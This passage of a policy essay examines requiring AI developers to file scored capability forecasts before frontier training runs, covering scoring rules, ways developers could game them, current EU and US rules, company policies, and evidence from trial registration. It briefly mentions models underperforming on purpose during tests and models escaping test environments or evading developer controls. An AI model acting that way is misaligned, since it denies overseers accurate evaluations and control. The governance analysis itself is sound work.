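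A good record may also stop being relevant when training methods change. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested ways of predicting when a skill would appear, using 466 training runs of small models. Confidence levels that fitted one kind of training did not carry over to another, and one group of methods that had looked spectacular failed a preregistered test. The same project later successfully forecast when a simple copying mechanism would form in language models, so forecasts of this kind can work. But a regulator should be slow to give AI developers anything like the Department of Energy's exemption for offices with a good record.

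### Four ways to cheat

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the developer cares about the score and cannot control the result. When either condition fails, a developer could take advantage in at least four ways.

**Wide ranges.** A developer that predicts a benchmark score between 0 and 100 percent is never wrong. The interval score gives it a 100-point penalty every time, but the company may not mind if a bad score has little consequence and a surprise leads to a pause in training. The gate can penalize wide ranges more strongly. *Certified Safe* already calls for safeguards somewhat stronger than the expected model would need, and a regulator could go further by requiring safeguards suited to the top of the stated range, which would make a vague forecast expensive. The company would then be tempted to lower the top of its range, so the regulator would have to penalize results above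 the range heavily enough to outweigh what the company saves on security.

Underestimating a dangerous model is worse than overestimating a harmless one, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Chan warns that developers would respond by exaggerating their forecasts. They may also exaggerate to impress investors. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each forecast and looking for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

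The regulator could also ask for a ceiling that the developer is 95 percent sure the model will not exceed, instead of a best guess. The quantile score, which Bracher and colleagues describe, then gives a penalty of 0.95 for each point by which the result exceeds the ceiling and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. If the result is 74, a ceiling of 70 gets a penalty of 3.8 and a ceiling of 90 gets 0.8. Although the penalty per point is 19 times as large for underestimates, the developer still minimizes its expected penalty by stating its honest 95 percent ceiling. However, the penalty per point for exaggeration is so small that a company with a commercial reason to exaggerate could easily accept it.

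A developer whose model turns out stronger than forecast can bring the model's score back into range through weak elicitation, which means testing it badly, with poor tools or too few attempts. Most developers already separate the staff who test models from those who build them, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but both groups work for the same company. An outside team would have less reason to want a low score. The Forum also advises investigating unexpectedly low results, which may come from a faulty test or from a model underperforming on purpose.

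Testers would have to test the model twice. To score the forecast fairly, they must use the tools and budget named in the declaration. They should then judge the danger using the best tools they have, even if those did not exist when the developer wrote its forecast. Neither test shows the most the model can do, because someone may soon build better tools.

A developer that predicted a score of 65 percent can watch the checkpoints and end training when the model reaches it. The forecast will be almost perfect but will show nothing about the developer's understanding.

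The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters cannot influence what they predict. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) drops this assumption. In one version of its model, the true probability moves part of the way toward the expert's forecast. If it moves a quarter of the way, an expert who initially believes the probability is 80 percent gets the best expected Brier score by announcing 95 percent. The expert has then misreported a belief and raised the true probability to about 84 percent.

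Audits reduce the problem. If the expert also expects a penalty equal to the square of the misstatement, the expert's best announcement falls from 95 to 85 percent. But the auditor has to know roughly what an honest forecast would have been, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast can look as plausible as a true one.

Better scoring rules offer limited help. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for yes-or-no claims, a rule can bring an expert's best report arbitrarily close to what the expert believes once the forecast is public, provided the expert's influence is limited. It also proves that this is impossible for predictions with more than two outcomes, which is a reason to put the most important parts of a declaration in yes-or-no form. But no such rule would catch a developer that steers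 its model to the target, because that developer honestly believes it will hit the target.

A more practical remedy is to fix the stopping point in advance, as the sample declaration does, and check the computing logs. The developer could also give a forecast for each of several stopping points, such as 50, 60 and 65 percent after 2, 4 and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer stopped early, the regulator would score the forecast for the point where it stopped. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends scoring rules to forecasts that depend on an action not yet taken.

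The regulator must not discourage early stopping, though. A company that halts a run because the model is approaching a danger threshold is doing what the regulator wants, even if stopping spoils the forecast.

### Borrowing from physics review

The Department of Energy's use of a second estimator would also work well for AI training runs. A regulator could give an outside team the developer's trial-run data, ask it to forecast the same results, and compare the two average scores. In the sample declaration, an outside team that gave the attack a 30 percent chance would have received a penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.90 for the company, which gave it 5 percent. One event isn't enough to show who was right, because things with a 5 percent chance do happen. But a reviewer who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now consider the outside team's figure six times as likely to be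 correct as the company's.

The outside team would need confidential data, and if it used the same scaling laws as the company, it might make the same mistakes. A language model could make a competing forecast without company data. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked language models to predict benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests. They were poor at predicting exact scores but gave useful signals about which tests would be harder. An even simpler forecast is that the new model will behave like the last one, and OpenAI's simulation could not beat that forecast on average. A developer that cannot outperform these simple forecasts has shown little understanding of its model.

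A finished accelerator must meet a minimum level of performance. A similar minimum makes sense for a model's safeguards, such as refusing at least 99.9 percent of requests for help with biological weapons, but dangerous abilities need a maximum. Both limits would have to apply regardless of how accurate the forecast was. If a developer gave its model a 95 percent chance of crossing the danger threshold, and the model did cross it, the developer would get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 for a model it should not release.

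## Who could demand predictions before a run today?

No government requires all three of a prediction, an approval before training and a check afterward, although several can demand some of them. A rule can apply before training, before the company's own staff start using the finished model, or before release. Most current rules apply at release, when the developer can test the model and no longer needs to predict much. By then the model may already have done damage, if it has escaped from a test environment or someone has stolen it.

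### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty before a run. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power in advance, so one that plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations knows before it starts that it will cross the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total number of operations before pretraining begins.

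This notification covers the amount of computing, not what the model will be able to do. However, a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the model does not exist yet, that argument is a forecast, and the Commission can reject it. It is the only forecast that the Act itself provides for, and it comes from a company that wants lighter duties.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires more of companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must define risk tiers, which are levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities,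 and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Signatories must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties, much as Barnett and Thiergart recommend.

Suppose a company's best model can help an expert hacker, and the next tier is a model that can break into a well-protected network unaided. The company gives a 30 percent chance that it will have such a model by the end of June and 70 percent by the end of December. If the model arrives in May, the Brier penalties for the two forecasts are 0.49 and 0.09. Anyone with the document could calculate these penalties, but the Code does not require it. The estimate is also tied to a date rather than a particular run, so a company could make it come true by postponing the run.

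A signatory must have its safety framework, including these estimates, in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may therefore receive the estimates while training is under way. Signatories must review their frameworks annually, so the office could compare the estimates with the next year's version. Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable.

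Some of the Code's wording is loose, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that, under the Code, readers should interpret the commitments by their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On that reading, an estimate as vague as "not soon" would not be enough.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has less power over training, because the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model outside the EU and never offered it there might therefore have no obligations to the Commission.

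### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers a company as soon as the company starts a run it intends to take past that threshold, but it does not require the company to predict anything about the model.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

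Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to verify the companies' claims. One aim of this approach is to produce evidence for later policy. A record of predictions and results would be useful evidence, and companies could already include one in their frameworks.

If they did, SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would also matter. A company that predicted that a model would be harmless while its own staff expected it to be dangerous could be breaking the law. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, including forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

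New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which supported all three states' laws, describes them as transparency legislation.

### The federal government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report current or planned training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, covering plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

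In 2026 the government turned its attention to the release of models. The commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that by late July it was close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. It was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really refuse them.

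A company that had just lost its best products for twenty days would probably tell officials what its next model was likely to do if they asked. But an informal request would have no fixed form, and nobody outside the conversation could score the answer.

### What developers require of themselves

Company rules are the main checks that apply during training today. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, full evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

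A reviewer at that point could use forecasts like those of Khatri and colleagues, which extrapolate from a run's early results. The review could still stop the model from gaining more abilities in the rest of the run, but it would come too late to prevent those the model already had.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and release. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews resemble a shorter version of the Department of Energy's critical decisions, but OpenAI reviews its own projects, and the first review, before internal use, takes place when the model already exists.

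OpenAI has also publicly forecast a dangerous capability and then reported the result. It announced that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The forecast was useful as a warning, but it gave no probability, and "might" would have been true whatever the tests showed. OpenAI had apparently already run some tests on the model before the announcement.

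Anthropic once explicitly required forecasts. Its October 2024 safety policy told staff who tested a model to make an informal forecast of how likely the results were to improve with further training between then and the next full round of tests. The company has since rewritten the policy.

Most recently, in November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen its security and improve alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and that no incident caused the delay.

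The delay will probably have little effect on the pace of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research, including the work that leads to the next run, continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would matter more if the company kept it up, postponing fully automated AI research by about two weeks in Lifland's model. These estimates are very uncertain.

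Some outsiders can now see part of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic also has embedded evaluators. These evaluators could compare a developer's internal forecasts with later test results if the agreed scope of their work included it.

### Anthropic's changing proposals

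In 2026 Anthropic proposed several points at which a government could step in. In a June essay, Amodei called for the US government to require tests of frontier models, as it does for aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework published with the essay, argues that transparency is no longer enough.

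The June framework would let the government block or delay a model's deployment. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the framework would cover many recent models that SB 53 does not.

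In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

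A test of imminent danger would almost never stop a training run, because a model that does not exist yet cannot be an imminent threat. A forecast that the model had a 30 percent chance of becoming dangerous would give the government no grounds to act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after similar criticism from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

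Six weeks later Amodei proposed something much stronger. The outline in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has five parts:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training one or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
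- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- An agency could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the second and fifth parts together as close to a license to train. They would give a government agency the power to require a declaration before a run, and they would apply even when no danger is imminent.

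The outline's capability thresholds could hardly work without scored predictions, though it does not ask for them. To block a run because the model would cross a threshold, an agency has to predict the crossing before training starts. Otherwise it can only test checkpoints and step in once the model has the ability. If the agency relied on the developer's forecast, it would also need to know how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts had been.

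Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei suggested a similar cap in September but now favours capability thresholds, which reward companies for making models safer. Inspectors could check a computing cap by counting chips and operations, without relying on forecasts, but the cap would slow safe and dangerous projects alike. The better choice depends partly on how well people can predict capabilities. They have a poor record of predicting abilities that no earlier model had, which is a reason to prefer the cap for those abilities.

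Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgments. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature. Scored predictions would give both sides a record to argue from, though they would not remove the disputes.

Amodei proposes the waiting period for a different reason, but it would also give testers two or three months to compare a model with its declaration before the model helped build its successor.

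Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights two further conditions that Amodei wants. States would remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, so California could require declarations even if Congress did not. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the regulations. A court would look at a declaration only after something had gone wrong, but it could then see what the company had expected.

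### Other bills and proposals

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could change. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering risk thresholds, risk assessment, security and deployment decisions. The largest would also hire licensed outside verifiers for continuing assessments. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports.

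Restrepo's summary of the bill includes no approval step before training. But an under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for the frameworks and could probably make forecasts one of them without another act of Congress. The licensed verifiers could then check the results. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

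In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its own bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The bill would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, which is earlier than a rule about release would apply but still after training. It would also ban the most dangerous systems. If the ban covered training, someone would have to predict which planned models it applied to.

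In November, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security that identifies ten gaps in regulation. They include controls on training and internal use, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. The committee also points to a lack of statutory powers to access models. Without such powers, a government could not check a declaration unless the developer cooperated. Any new law would have to come from the government and Parliament, because the committee can only recommend one.

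At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a proposal similar to Pachocki's, in which developers would agree on limits among themselves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass it. Parekh points out that it gives governments no role and includes no means of enforcement. Companies could carry out such an agreement before training, but any of them could leave it.

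### Public supercomputers

Governments already review plans for large computing projects when they own the computers. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme gives researchers up to 60 percent of the time on the department's most powerful machines, at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Applicants explain their scientific goal, show that their software can use the machine efficiently, and list milestones with the computing time each one needs. Scientists in the field judge the proposal's merit, and staff at the computing centres judge whether it is technically ready. Awards last one to three years, and researchers who want to continue a project must report their progress.

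INCITE's review already has much of what a pre-run declaration would need, and the reviewers can enforce their decisions because they control the machine. But the milestones describe planned work, and nobody scores an applicant's probabilities. Without any new law, the programme could ask applicants who train AI models to predict the results, and these runs would be an easy place to test scoring rules.

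EuroHPC, a partnership of the European Commission, 35 countries and private members, also reviews proposals before awarding computing time. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes its rules as of 2024, which allotted up to 20 percent of the time on machines with AI chips to AI and other data-heavy work, and up to half the time on the most powerful machines to extremely large projects. Between 2021 and September 2023, EuroHPC received 120 applications related to AI, most of them for small test allocations.

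Public computers are unlikely to host frontier runs. Bas and Acelas list JUPITER, a German machine then under construction, at 2.38 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at the precision often used for AI. If one project got the whole 20 percent share for a year and ran at 40 percent efficiency, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That would be enough to train a large model, but not to run the many experiments that come before it. EuroHPC is also meant to serve many users. A cluster that Microsoft was reportedly building with Oracle in 2024 was about 17 times as powerful as JUPITER. Developers with access to such machines have no reason to submit to a public reviewer.

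### Boards, investors and cloud providers

A company's directors could already require a declaration of predictions before a run, because they can refuse to approve the spending. Some boards also have duties concerning safety. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation can require safeguards and halt a release. Anthropic's founders set up a trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the trust's members hold no shares in the company. Directors can see confidential data, so they are well placed to compare forecasts with results. But they depend on managers for most of what they know, and the public would not normally see the comparison.

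Investors can attach conditions to their money, and they can insist on an outside check when that money depends on the result. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with the right to cut the sum by half if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. That condition did not concern what a model could do, but one in another contract did. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached it.

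Shareholders in a listed company such as Anthropic have less power to demand predictions. US securities law punishes knowingly false forecasts, but a 1995 law protects most forecasts that come with adequate warnings, even if they prove wrong. This encourages companies to make forecasts, but it also gives them a reason to add warnings to each one and avoid precise numbers.

Cloud providers rent out many of the computers on which developers train models, and they know how many chips a customer uses and for how long. They could refuse to start a large job until the customer showed them an approved declaration. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider can confirm the size of a run, but it usually cannot see what the model is learning. Developers may also compete with their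 providers. Google supplies Anthropic with computing and owns part of it, but also competes with it, so Anthropic would not want to show Google a detailed forecast. A developer that trains models in its own data centers would not need a provider's permission.

### A publicly led project

The physics procedure would fit most directly if governments paid for the training run. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes such a project, in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier models in partnership with private companies. Belfield thinks the project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than development led by large technology companies or by a single state.

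The partnership's funders could adopt the Department of Energy's critical-decision process almost unchanged. They would first agree on what they needed a model for, then compare ways to get one, including buying access to an existing model. Once small experiments had shown what the training recipe could do, the team would submit its declaration, at the stage when a physics project sets its baseline. An outside group would use the same data to make a second forecast. The funders would release the money for the full run only if both forecasts were acceptable. Testers would then compare the finished model with the original declaration.

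Public funding would not prevent overoptimistic forecasts. Officials who had promised their governments a powerful model would have reason to approve an optimistic declaration, just as the Super Collider's sponsors had reason to believe in foreign contributions that never came. The independent estimator would therefore matter as much in a public AI project as it does at the Department of Energy.

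The project would also need far more money than physics receives. Every quarter, Anthropic spends about eight times the department's yearly particle physics budget on computing and infrastructure. Bas and Acelas suggest starting smaller, using Europe's AI supercomputing centres as a pilot for a "CERN for AI".

A public project would govern only its own runs, so private developers could keep training outside it unless governments also restricted them. Belfield's paper pairs the project with domestic regulation, an international agency to monitor it, and an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries that do not take part.

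### Powers, timing and checks

| Body or proposal | Power | When it acts | Prediction required | Later check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Fines and limits on sale in the EU | Notice can be due before training; other powers apply mainly once a model is on the market | Only the amount of computing | The Commission can evaluate the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies promise not to continue if risks are unacceptable | Throughout development | When the company will pass its highest risk tier so far | No scoring required |
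| California, New York and Illinois laws | Compulsory disclosure and fines | Mainly at release; California also covers internal use | None | Incident reports; California also bans misleading statements |
| US federal review | Voluntary, with some pressure behind it | Before release | None | Evaluation of the finished model |
| OpenAI's own rules | The company can stop its own work | During reinforcement learning, before internal use and before release | Safety documents, with no set forecasts | Company reviews and embedded assessors |
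| Anthropic's own steps | The company can delay its own work | Before pretraining, before use in research and before release | None | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's outline (proposed) | Government could block a model | Before training, internal use and release | A risk assessment, which would need forecasts | Government or licensed testers |
| Anthropic's draft bill (under revision) | Government could block a model that posed an imminent danger | Before release or during use | None | Registered evaluators |
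| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Federal rules for company frameworks | Continuing, with no approval before training | None, unless officials add one | Licensed verifiers |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (proposed) | Compulsory testing and a ban on some systems | Before internal use or release | None for testing; a ban on training would need one | Independent testers |
| *Guardrails for growth* (parliamentary report) | None; the committee can only recommend | Covers training, internal use and release | Safety evidence before release | Independent verification |
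| INCITE and EuroHPC | Reviewers can refuse computing time | Before the run | Scientific goals and planned work | Progress reports |
| Boards and investors | They can refuse money | Before the run | Whatever they choose to ask for | Usually private |
| Cloud providers | They can refuse service | Before and during the run | None at present | Records of computing use |
| Publicly led project (proposed) | Funders could withhold money | At every stage | A full declaration | Tests against the original declaration |

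## What would the requirement gain, and what would it cost?

No government requires a full pre-run declaration yet, so nobody can measure its effects. The case for it has to rest on how it would work and on what happened in other fields when people had to commit themselves in advance.

### How declarations could help

A forecast gives a developer time to prepare. Suppose training takes three months, and the company needs four months to secure its data centers well enough for a model that can break into protected networks. If the company starts the security work only after testing the finished model, the model will be poorly guarded for four months. Starting when training begins, because the company has declared a fair chance of such a model, would cut that to one month.

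The forecast need not be precise for this purpose. Suppose the early security work costs $20 million and would prevent a theft that would do $400 million of damage. The work is worth doing if the chance of that theft is above 5 percent, so a forecast of 10 percent or 40 percent would justify it and a forecast of 1 percent would not. But developers are worst at predicting abilities that no earlier model had, which are the ones they would most need extra time to prepare for.

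Declarations could also give warning during training, when a checkpoint departs from its forecast. Outsiders now learn of such surprises late. Cotra and Denain date the acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining to February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the figures until November. If OpenAI had declared an expected loss for each run, a regulator would have learned of the change months earlier, either from the forecast or from a result that didn't match it.

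Over several runs, the scores would show which developers forecast well, and a regulator could give more weight to those developers' claims. That would give developers a reason to spend more on prediction, especially on predicting behaviour, which earns them less money than predicting loss.

Weather forecasting gives some reason to hope that developers could learn to predict well. American forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965, and in the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found those probabilities very well calibrated. When forecasters said 30 percent, it rained about 30 percent of the time. But forecasters make a prediction every day and see the result the next, so they get far more practice than a developer that trains a few large models a year.

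### Heart trials before and after registration

A more basic benefit is that nobody can choose the measure of success after seeing the result. Medicine provides evidence on this. A drug trial measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking good on any one measure by luck. If researchers record ten unrelated measures, the drug has a 22 percent chance of looking good on at least one, and they can present that one as the main result.

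ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry that opened in 2000, lets researchers commit to a main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). (This Kaplan is a health researcher, not the Anthropic scientist.) Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent).

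Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, they found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If they had been free to call that the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

This suggests that registration caused the drop but cannot prove it, because the registered trials are exactly the trials from the later period. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. A switch to harder tests does not seem to explain the drop either. Among the trials in their tables that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, successes fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. But ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which left less for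 a new drug to add, and approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry existed, so their researchers registered after the projects had begun. If registration did make the difference, it did so by committing researchers before publication. An AI developer that named its tests halfway through training would likewise be unable to run 50 benchmarks and announce the best ten, but it would have lost much of the time it needed to prepare safeguards.

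### Registered reports and switched outcomes

Psychology's registered reports are closer to a gate, because a journal's reviewers read the plan of a study and decide whether to publish it before the researchers collect any data. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 of these reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96 percent reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of the registered reports.

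Researchers choose which format to use, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Forty-one of the 71 registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may pick a study to repeat because they doubt it. But among the 30 that tested new ideas, only half found support for their hypothesis. The rate was 96 percent in papers whose plans nobody had seen beforehand, and it is hard to believe that those psychologists were right so much more often. AI developers' published forecasts deserve similar suspicion, since the companies choose which ones to publish.

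A 2021 study suggests that reviewing research in advance does not make it less original. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports, which are reviewed before the results are known, and similar ordinary papers. The registered reports scored clearly higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity.

Registering an outcome does not ensure that researchers report it, though. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 147 trials with a properly registered main outcome and found that in 46 of them, or 31 percent, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. They could tell what kind of result the change favoured in 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result.

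Ben Goldacre's team then checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in 2015. Only 9 of the 67 trials reported their outcomes as planned. In the other 58, researchers had dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The counts show that these journals often failed to use the registry, even though they had access to it. Some of the changes were probably harmless, and the counts do not show how many altered a trial's conclusion.

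A regulator would therefore need staff whose job was to compare each AI declaration with the results. Unlike medical editors, who cannot rerun a trial, they could have outsiders test the model again.

None of this research shows that scoring makes people better at forecasting. Researchers who register a trial specify the outcome that will count but give no probability, so there is nothing to score. The evidence for fixing the tests in advance is stronger than the evidence that developers will learn to predict.

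### What AI experts think of registering large runs

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what leading AI developers should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people and 51 replied. Of the respondents, 78.4 percent agreed that developers should register large training runs with a government body beforehand, and 9.8 percent disagreed.

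The experts agreed with almost everything on the list, so this support is less strong than it sounds. Registration averaged 1.06 on a scale from −2 to 2 and ranked 43rd out of 50 practices. Academics rated it higher (1.64) than company staff did (0.87), though the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Support was much stronger for a risk assessment before training, which 94.1 percent favoured and which averaged 1.65. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement across the list, and they deliberately left open which government body would keep the register.

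Some respondents suggested practices of their own that come closer to a scored declaration. One wanted developers to publish an annual report comparing the predicted and actual impacts of their work. Another wanted public predictions of how often harmful incidents would happen.

A later survey asked the more useful question of whether a measure would work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) had 76 experts rate 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk. The measures included registering large runs and using forecast capabilities to assess risks before training. The study recommended eight measures as priorities, including outside audits of finished models but neither of these two. Depending on the kind of risk, 62 to 87 percent of experts agreed that such audits would reduce it.

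For each measure, at least 91 percent of the experts considered it technically feasible. But some of the 24 who commented on feasibility doubted that anyone could forecast particular harms before training. The ratings may also be too generous, because Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that a competent regulator would oversee each measure. Only 7.9 percent of the participants worked in industry.

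Together, the surveys suggest that experts would accept advance notice of large runs but expect testing finished models to help more. Neither team asked about scored predictions, and both surveys predate most of the existing forecasting research.

### Delay and rivals

A company that waits for approval may lose its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run "very substantial". He considers it substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The argument is that if one careful country adds a six-week review to every run, the technology will arrive almost as soon, but less careful developers will build it.

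A delay in training would set the field as a whole back very little. In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about half a day or less per week of delay. Lifland thinks the true postponement would be slightly longer.

Other measures slow progress much more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to study a compulsory wait before developers may use a new AI model for AI research. The wait applies to each new AI model, so the delays add up. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable.

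| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, as above | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait, as above | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
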